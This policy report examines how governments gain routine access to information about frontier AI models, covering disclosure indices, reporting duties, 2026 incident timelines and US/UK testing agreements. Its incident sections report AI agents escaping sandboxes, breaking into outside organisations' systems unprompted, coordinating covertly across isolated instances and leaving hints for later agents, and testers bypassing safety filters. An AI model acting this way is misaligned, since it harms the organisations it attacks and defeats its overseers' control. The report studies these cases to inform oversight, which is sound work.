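# Regulator access to information about frontier AI models without a formal investigation

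## What routine access means and what a regulator might ask for

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers, though each law sets its own threshold for who counts as one, often based on the computing power used in training. A public authority can learn about these companies' models through a formal investigation, which is a proceeding against a named firm that it suspects of breaking the law, or through routine access, which is any arrangement that gives it information about a developer or model without a formal investigation. Older industries already have such arrangements. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) cites aviation regulators, who may inspect new aircraft technology, and financial regulators,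 who have privileged access to new financial products. Governments have begun to build similar arrangements for AI, but they disagree about how far these should reach.

### The information gap

A developer knows what data went into a model, how much computing power the training took, which tests went badly and what its own staff use the model for. An authority without routine access knows only what the company chose to publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of public disclosure. The average was 40.69, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall came from a harder test, with 55 new indicators and stricter versions of others, so the low average is better evidence of poor disclosure than the decline is. Companies disclosed least about how they build their models. Of the 34 indicators on data, computing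 power, methods and cost, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each satisfied three at most. The scores cover the flagship models of May 2025, when hardly any law required disclosure. IBM, which sells mainly to other businesses, scored 95, so a company can publish far more than most do.

Developers also control how the evidence is produced. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall) draws on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to argue that AI firms may have incentives to conceal or distort what they know about risks. That history explains why an authority might want information that the company did not select, though it does not prove misconduct by AI developers. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official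 knew it existed. Governments also need information to do due diligence on the AI systems they buy, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes.

### Three meanings of "without a formal investigation"

Routine access can mean that an authority may look into a firm without suspecting it of breaking the law, as a food inspector visits a restaurant nobody has complained about. It can also mean that the authority has not opened a proceeding, though officials may suspect something and write to the firm to find out whether there is a case. Or it can mean that nobody makes an individual request, because a standing duty requires every firm of a certain kind to send the information, much as people file tax returns.

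A law can grant one of these without the others. An official who suspects a firm can send it a letter without opening a proceeding. The restaurant visit needs no suspicion, but an official still picked the restaurant. Which of these the law grants affects how much a firm has to fear. Officials who can pick whom to ask without giving a reason could single out a company for political ends. A standing duty on all developers removes most of that choice, but it yields only what lawmakers thought to ask for in advance, and AI changes faster than statutes do.

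### The forms of access

Publication reveals the least about a company. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large frontier developers to post on their websites a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. This is a transparency requirement, a duty to publish information. A reporting requirement is a duty to give information to a government body, usually in confidence. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) compares the strengths of each. Published material reaches academics, civil society groups and other companies, who together have far more resources to examine it than one agency. But publication can expose trade secrets, so the documents have to stay fairly general. A confidential report can include more detail, though fewer people can spot its errors.

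Developers have accepted this division in principle. Sixteen companies promised public transparency in the 2024 Frontier AI Safety Commitments, except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They said they should still share the more detailed information with trusted actors, including their home governments (quoted in Belfield, 2025, *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*).

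A scheduled report is due at fixed intervals or at a fixed stage, whether or not anyone asks for it. Under SB 53, developers send the state a quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, meaning use of a model within the company, often before or without public release. An incident report is due after a specified event. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

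In a request for information, the authority chooses what to ask and demands named documents or written answers by a deadline. The British government made a similar request, without legal force, when it asked several leading AI companies for details of their safety practices, which it then published. Hands-on access lets officials or their experts run tests on the model itself. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests and answers. According to Charnock and colleagues, the testers found ways around these filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them.

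Continuous supervision gives a regulator the most access. Officials assigned to one firm can see its records and talk to its staff at any time, as they already can at the largest American banks. Barnett suggests resident inspectors for AI developers, like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

A company may rank these forms differently. It might prefer a confidential visit from an inspector to a web page that its competitors can read. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, distinguishes information sharing, a continuing two-way exchange that depends on trust, from reports triggered by a defined event. It warns that rules which conflate the two could damage the cooperation they are meant to support. This is a good reason to define a reporting duty narrowly and leave room for informal exchange alongside it,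 but a weaker reason to have no duty, since companies can leave an informal exchange whenever they have bad news to share.

### What an official might ask for

*From Principles to Rules* (2024) calls the relevant categories of information "relatively clear", and the European Union has since written a documentation list into law. In 2024, Kolt and colleagues covered most of the kinds of information listed below, and Charnock and colleagues added detail on internal use.

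| Information | What it tells an official | What a leak would do |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and size | How the model works, and which earlier models it resembles | Hand competitors design choices that were expensive to find |
| Training compute (the number of calculations in training) | A rough guide to capability, and whether the model crosses a legal threshold | Alert competitors to a new model long before its release |
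| Training data | Whether the model learned from hazardous material, such as laboratory protocols for dangerous biology | Expose commercial sources and the company's methods of selection |
| Evaluation results | What the model can do, for instance find and exploit software flaws | Point criminals to its most useful abilities and harm the company's reputation |
| Safeguards | How the developer blocks misuse and monitors the model | Show attackers what they have to evade |
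| Security | Whether an outsider or an employee could steal the model | Give a thief a plan of the defences |
| Internal use | Which tasks the company gives its own models, and how closely people check the work | Reveal working methods and push competitors to automate faster |
| Model weights (the numbers learned in training) | Anything that tests on the model can reveal | Let whoever holds them run the model |

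Weights are the model itself, while the other items only describe it. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a small cluster can run the trained model, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy has been deleted. An authority therefore has good reason not to hold weights. It seldom needs to, because its experts can test a model on the developer's own machines. It can instead ask who possesses the weights and how they protect them, information that a 2023 US executive order required companies to report.

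An official can learn little from an evaluation score alone, though evaluation results seem the easiest information to hand over. Wan and colleagues found that companies publish many evaluations but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, and a model trained on the answers will score too high. Kolt and colleagues include the code and data behind a result among the things a developer should document. They also warn that a company required to disclose its safety tests has a reason to run fewer of them. Lawmakers could respond by requiring specific tests as well as disclosure, but newer models may soon outgrow the tests written into law.

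On safeguards, Charnock and colleagues distinguish the training methods that shape a model's behaviour from the specific monitors and filters that catch violations. A description of the training methods gives an attacker little help, but details of how a monitor is set up may reveal exactly what it misses. Those details also make outside review worthwhile. David Rein of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

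Internal use is the hardest for outsiders to see, because a company can work with a model for months before it publishes anything about it. Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions. Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them? How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones? What safeguards apply? What proportion of the changes to the systems that train frontier models does a human expert review, and how? They propose a new report every 90 days or after any significant change, whichever comes sooner. They concede that outsiders would struggle to verify the answers. They did not study how much staff and time the reports would require, so their expectation that later ones would require little is a guess.

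### Different detail for different recipients

The idea of sorting information about frontier AI by recipient comes from Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at the frontier developer Google DeepMind. They name three recipients, which are government bodies, other developers, and independent experts in universities and civil society. In their scheme, only government bodies receive details of development, such as architecture, computing power, data and training runs under way. All three receive information on risks and on the measures against them, including test results, accidents and near misses.

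The aim is to give each recipient the information it can act on. If a developer learns that a competitor's model can write working malware, it can check its own models for the same ability without knowing the competitor's training method. Only developers that contribute information receive any, which gives the others a reason to join. Information can be sorted the same way inside government, where a biosecurity agency might see material that other departments do not.

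Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a technique for making a model follow its developer's intentions fits both of the scheme's categories, because it is both a commercial asset and a safety measure. A more serious problem is that the scheme reserves information for government based on its commercial value more than its danger. In their biology example, only government receives the list of biological training data, but other developers and outside experts also receive results on whether the model can explain how to acquire or synthesise a pandemic pathogen. A malicious reader would much rather have the test results, which the proposal relies on recipients' information security to protect. Charnock and colleagues, writing two years later, pay more attention to the harm a leak would do. Under their proposal, the public gets summaries, and sensitive detail goes over secure channels to regulators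 and trusted evaluators.

Either way, government receives the most information, so it has to be able to handle it. Kolt and colleagues ask for secure storage, the technical skill to understand the reports, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to respond impartially. They expect these to take significant time and talent to build. Without secure storage, an authority becomes another target for thieves, and it needs technical staff to judge the reports it collects.

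### Five questions for every arrangement

Arrangements as different as a web page and a resident inspector become comparable through the same five questions.

1. What triggers access: a date, an event, an official's decision or the company's own judgement?
2. What does the developer hand over: a summary, the underlying documents or the chance to test the model?
3. Who receives it: the public, one agency, several agencies or outside experts?
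4. Who checks it: nobody, an independent auditor or officials with the means to run their own tests?
5. What follows a refusal: nothing, bad publicity, a fine or a court order?

A voluntary promise can leave the terms of access largely to the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, quotes one developer's undertaking to share information with government. The undertaking applies only if the developer itself concludes that a model has reached a critical capability and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The information "may include" the model's relevant characteristics and test results, and the reviewers note that the content is discretionary. The developer does not name the "appropriate government authorities" that would receive it or provide for any outside check. Because the developer only "aims" to share,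 it can withhold the information without breaking the undertaking.

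## The AI incidents of 2026: what companies knew and when governments learned it

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each had to admit that their AI agents had got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Most of the known cases happened during training or testing, when no customer was there to notice, so governments depended on the developer or the victim to tell them.

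Few governments had a rule for such events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, the United States still has no federal law that clearly requires a company to report a breakout, and state laws define a reportable incident so narrowly that no breakout so far has clearly qualified.

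The table gives four dates for each case. A company could not report an event before discovering it, so we measure its delay from the discovery to the first notice to a government. A dash means that the accounts cited here don't give the date.

| Case | Event | Company's discovery | First notice to a government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal | 19 June (Australian time) | By 12 August | 10 September, to the affected agency | Late September, by the prime minister |
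| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face to the police; OpenAI told the EU before going public | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | — | To the EU, before publication | 30 July |
| Google and three companies | During an outside laboratory's test | — | — | Nearly two months later, after a newspaper asked |
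| OpenAI and RubyGems | May | — | No formal report to the EU by 18 September | 11 September, by outside researchers |
| OpenAI and a German wiki | 11 May to 2 July | — | Accounts conflict | By 7 September, by outside researchers |

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is the best documented. In June, during an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance system. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public, but no individual's records, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*.

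Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released on 23 November. OpenAI did not know about the breach for up to 54 days. It found the evidence in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it had begun because of the Hugging Face attack in July. Its security team had recorded the case by 12 August.

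Another 29 days passed before OpenAI told anyone in Australia. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", ITPro reports. During that time, Services Australia did not know about the flaw the agent had used and so could not fix it, and anyone else who found it could have used it. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 34 days after OpenAI had recorded the breach.

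OpenAI emailed its notice at 2.42 am on 10 September to an address where Services Australia collects security tips from the public. Staff first looked at it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and rated its impact as low. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which the government had launched earlier that year, learned of it the same day, after an aide to the minister asked by text message whether anyone had told the institute.

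Officials also did not rush to make the breach public. On 18 September the agency's chief information security officer wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September and complained that the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government. He was right about the four weeks in which OpenAI knew about the breach and did not report it, but the next nine days of delay occurred within his own government.

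OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation, as Fischer and Presta note. On 6 October Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised again before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now notified affected parties immediately, was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, and would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

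The executive had been sent to repair relations with a government, so he could say little else. Still, he abandoned the company's only stated reason for waiting when he made the remark about partial information.

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, detected the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI, whose agents were responsible. On 16 July it disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken in and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI identified itself five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own technical report, published in August, dates the attack to 11 to 13 July and the company's discovery to 20 July, a week after the attack ended and a day before its public disclosure.

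In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI said that models under test had escaped their sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from outside systems. Hugging Face had by then reconstructed more than 17,000 records of the agents' activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A week later, Hugging Face was still the better source, as Fortune pointed out in the headline of *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

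OpenAI published its full report in late August and also let METR, the independent evaluator, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, objected that almost everything known about the incident came from the company responsible. The reports by Hugging Face and METR weaken that complaint, but METR could examine the incident only because OpenAI allowed it to. Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to investigate an attack by AI agents, whereas Services Australia had not noticed its own intruder in almost three months.

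### Anthropic, Google and the cases outsiders found

Anthropic announced on 30 July that some of its Claude models had hacked three organisations during security tests. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reported that the company had misconfigured the tests and that the cases went back to April. Without the date Anthropic discovered the breaches, it is unclear how long the company was unaware of them and how long it took to prepare its announcement. Anthropic later published what Fischer and Presta call a comprehensive report on the incidents.

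Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. Having an outside tester did not make the incident public. A laboratory may be reluctant to announce the results of a test that a developer has let it run, unless a law or contract requires disclosure.

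Independent researchers uncovered two more cases involving OpenAI. On 11 September a group reported that the company's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the more serious claim. Euractiv published this account on 18 September in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*.

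The other case concerned DseWiki, a German site for software developers that its users can edit. Anyone could read the site, but the activity came to light only through four outside researchers, who found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had used it to leave results and hints for later agents. Some agents also tried to exploit flaws in the site. The researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026).

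### What OpenAI told the European Union

The EU's AI Act already required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures (Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, and do not count as admissions of wrongdoing.

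OpenAI notified the Commission about the Hugging Face incident. A spokesman confirmed this on 23 July but declined to give details, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. A week later, officials said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before going public, The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports. Both did so before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the duty.

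It is less clear that the Act required them to. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta point out that the Hugging Face attack arguably caused none of these. The Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count too, but its guidance is not binding. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, raises a different problem, which is that Article 2(8) exempts testing before a product reaches the market.

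That exemption applies to only part of the case because one of the two models OpenAI was testing, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance notes. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

OpenAI seems to have read the duty narrowly. A Commission spokesman told Euractiv that the company had filed no formal report on RubyGems by 18 September, although the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with OpenAI. News accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident. ABC Color wrote on 7 September that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, and presented it as a report about the wiki. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported that case. The spokesman quoted by ABC Color did not say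 which incident the report described or when it had arrived, so he may have meant a report on the Hugging Face incident.

Fischer and Presta write that by October the AI Office had judged OpenAI's disclosure on Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the office is also investigating Anthropic. The office's complaint was that OpenAI had disclosed too little. A company that files no incident report, for fear of inviting a formal investigation, still risks one if somebody else finds the incident.

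### Would a duty to report have been faster?

Supporters of mandatory reporting conclude from these cases that voluntary disclosure is too slow. Their best evidence is the Medicare case, in which OpenAI took four weeks to give the Australian government information it needed. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law. By contrast, OpenAI told the EU, which required companies to report incidents, about the Hugging Face attack within about a day of discovering it.

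However, the comparison makes the EU's rule look more effective than it is, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public and gone to the police, so OpenAI could not have kept it quiet for long. The same duty produced no formal report where no victim had spoken up, as with RubyGems. A reporting deadline has little effect if the company can decide that the incident falls outside the definition.

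The opposing argument is that a developer cannot report what it has not noticed. In the Medicare case, up to 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email passed before OpenAI knew about the breach. A deadline that runs from discovery would have shortened the delay by up to 29 days there and by almost nothing in the Hugging Face case. It might also discourage a company from looking for incidents, much as Kolt and colleagues feared that a duty to disclose safety tests would lead to fewer tests.

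This is a sound objection to relying on incident reports alone, but authorities could still have asked about monitoring earlier. OpenAI already held the records that revealed the Medicare breach but had not searched them for this kind of behaviour. Months before, an official could have asked how the company monitored its agents and how often anyone reviewed their activity, much like the questions that Charnock and colleagues propose. The EU's duty to "keep track of" incidents also supports asking about monitoring, and after the July disclosures a Commission official stressed that developers needed to monitor properly.

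Opponents of a new duty can also point to the detailed reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published without being ordered to. These contain far more than a company could write within a day or two of a breach, and a badly drafted rule might lead companies to publish brief legal notices instead. But a company can send a short early warning so that the victim can fix the vulnerability, then publish a full report once it understands what happened. OpenAI now says it works this way, giving immediate notice followed by regular updates.

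OpenAI also set itself deadlines in mid-September, when it announced a framework for publishing incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure and within twelve if they needed a minor investigation. By then, the Medicare breach had been in its files for five weeks. On 18 September, an aide in Gallagher's office emailed Services Australia to ask whether the breach fell into either category and whether OpenAI was going to publish it. The agency's security chief agreed that this would be good to know and said he would contact the company.

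## Voluntary testing agreements in the United Kingdom and the United States

The British and American governments test frontier models before public release, though neither country's law requires developers to take part. The AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, does the testing in Britain, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does it in the United States. In 2026 the White House added two more voluntary arrangements, an executive order in June and an agreement with six companies in September.

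| Arrangement | Date | What the developer offers | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with the AI Security Institute | Since 2023 | Models before release | The Institute |
| Agreements with CAISI | 2024, extended in May 2026 | Models before and after release, often with weaker safeguards | CAISI and experts from other agencies |
| Framework under the June order | August 2026 | Models with advanced hacking abilities, up to 30 days before other partners get them | Federal agencies |
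| White House accord | September 2026 | Internal controls and an outside audit | The company's own board |

### What the testers receive

CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with it since 2024. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counts these five as every major American lab, although Meta is not among them.

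The agreements let officials evaluate a model before and after its release. According to CAISI, developers frequently hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Officials need these versions because a filter that blocks dangerous requests also keeps them from measuring the ability they are testing for. Experts from other agencies can join the tests, some of which take place in classified facilities. By May the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. In its announcement, the center also promises joint research and information-sharing, but mentions no right to see training data, architecture or records of internal use.

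The British Institute works in much the same way. Its agreements give it access to models before deployment, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. It also tries to bypass the models' safeguards. Before Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the Institute, the US government, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent a combined thousands of hours trying to get past the model's filters, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

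The two testers are not equally secure. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes the Institute as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. CAISI had no permanent legal standing when it signed the May agreements, and its previous director, Collin Burns, had held the post for four days. White House officials had objected to his ties to Anthropic, his former employer, according to press reports that Tom's Hardware cites. By November the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that this had raised concerns about the center's independence.

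### What the tests found

The Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release and reported results on 28 September. The testers switched off the filters that block hacking requests and gave the model tasks in a fully simulated environment. In 29.2% of runs, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked to, going through software that the targets relied on (a supply-chain attack). An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

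An official who had read only a list of Astra's hacking abilities would have known that the model could carry out such an attack, but not how often it did so unprompted in the test. The figure doesn't predict how the public version behaves, because that version has its filters on and real networks differ from simulated ones. The comparison with the older model is more informative, since both faced the same kind of test and the newer one attacked unprompted more than four times as often.

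Access to several companies' models also allows comparisons that no single developer can make. In December 2025 the Institute published a review of two years of testing, summarised in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, an improvement of roughly 40 times. But testers could still bypass every system's safeguards, and protection varied between companies.

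The two governments differ in how much they tell the public. The Institute has published numerical results, though those for Astra came out weeks after its release. In its May announcement, CAISI gave the number of its evaluations but no findings. CAISI researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards that summer, and the public learned their conclusion from the developer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

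Tests before release also cover only part of the risk. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, notes that developers treat many of their evaluations as rough stand-ins for real use. Results can change with the tools connected to a model. Pre-release tests can't show what a company does with a model internally, such as running the test in which OpenAI's agent entered the Australian Medicare portal.

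### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) concerns models that are good at hacking. It required several agencies to develop a classified set of tests within 60 days and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

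The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company can ask whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the company and the government choose together. The period ends when those partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. An earlier draft asked for 90 days of access, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

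The order requires protection for the developer's confidential information and intellectual property. It also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a company can decline to take part without breaking any rule. The threshold measures only cyber abilities, so the framework would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. CAISI's separate agreements would have to cover such a model.

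*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finished the framework on time, in early August. The White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not read the terms on which companies were giving the government access.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with nobody outside the agency to catch mistakes. The order also gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, who get early access to the best models. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments, because they already hold security clearances and do not depend on developers for funding.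 The agencies would still make the final decision.

Keeping the tests themselves secret is justified because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and the questions might interest hackers. This doesn't justify hiding the rest of the framework, since the length of access, the treatment of trade secrets and the rules for choosing partners would be of little use to an attacker. RUSI contrasts the American arrangement with the EU's AI Act, a published law that sets out the government's powers of access.

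### The June directive against Anthropic

Developers also have reason to be wary of opening their models to officials because a government might use what it learns against a company it dislikes. Anthropic and the Trump administration were already on bad terms. In March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called that designation "Orwellian".

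On 9 June, a week after the executive order, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public. It gave Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it suspended access for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

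The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic said at the time that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. Anthropic later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models, some much weaker, and said that all could produce the same demonstration. That would make the finding a poor reason to withdraw Fable 5, but the account comes from the company that wanted the directive lifted. The administration said it feared that hostile actors could get around the safeguards and misuse the models (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

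On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the letter. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, although it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

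Anthropic published its own list of commitments the same day. It promised to give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and to have its own staff work beside them. It also promised to notify officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, show them its misuse reports before publication, and set aside computing power for their research. Some of this continued earlier work. But the government had just shut down Anthropic's main product, so the company was in a weak position to refuse. RUSI remarks that the directive shows governments can also command what companies offer voluntarily.

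It is reasonable to suspect a political motive, because the government had quarrelled with Anthropic, gave it little evidence and used a drastic measure against a flaw that the company considered minor. But the evidence doesn't prove one. Officials had a report of a flaw, and they relaxed the order within weeks. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

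However, the case is a weak argument against government access. The Commerce Department relied on export-control powers and another company's research, so it could have issued the directive even if no official had tested Fable 5, and refusing access would not have protected Anthropic. Government testing may even have helped the company, since CAISI's researchers examined the old and new safeguards and thought well of both.

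The episode better supports fixed rules. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". RUSI adds that companies are easier to pressure when they negotiate access one by one, and that a common standard would help them resist. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal would not stop a determined administration from singling out a company, but the company could use those criteria to challenge the decision in court.

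### Does the White House now approve releases?

The executive order disclaims any power to license model releases, though some accounts of 2026 suggest that the administration now approves new models in effect. The June directive partly supports these accounts, and Anthropic wrote that it restored Mythos 5 after the government's "approval". However, that approval relaxed a restriction on one company and created no procedure for others.

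There is better evidence that the White House controlled access for foreign testers. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the British Institute test it beforehand, the first time it had left the Institute out. The Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received the model. Later that month Anthropic and OpenAI launched more models, and Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold them from the Institute until American officials had tested them. A senior official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes both episodes.

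The official's remark is hard to reconcile with the Institute's early tests of Fable 5 and Astra, unless the policy means only that American testers go first. The policy later changed. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the Institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited weeks of talks with the US government and the companies, some of them held at a gathering King Charles hosted in Scotland, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. NDTV Profit, carrying a Bloomberg report, described this as the reversal of a policy that had "required White House approval first".

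For a time, the White House decided when a foreign government could test American models, but the evidence does not establish that it approves public releases. No published rule requires developers to wait for permission, though the unpublished framework could contain an understanding about timing. Developers have also known since June that the government can take a model off the market within hours, which gives them a strong reason to seek its agreement before a launch.

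### The accord and the outside evaluators

On 29 September President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term he now prefers to artificial intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

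The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. The auditor's findings go to the board rather than the government. The companies will meet to agree on standards, but the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor prescribes a test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. A company can therefore choose its own auditor and influence what counts as a pass.

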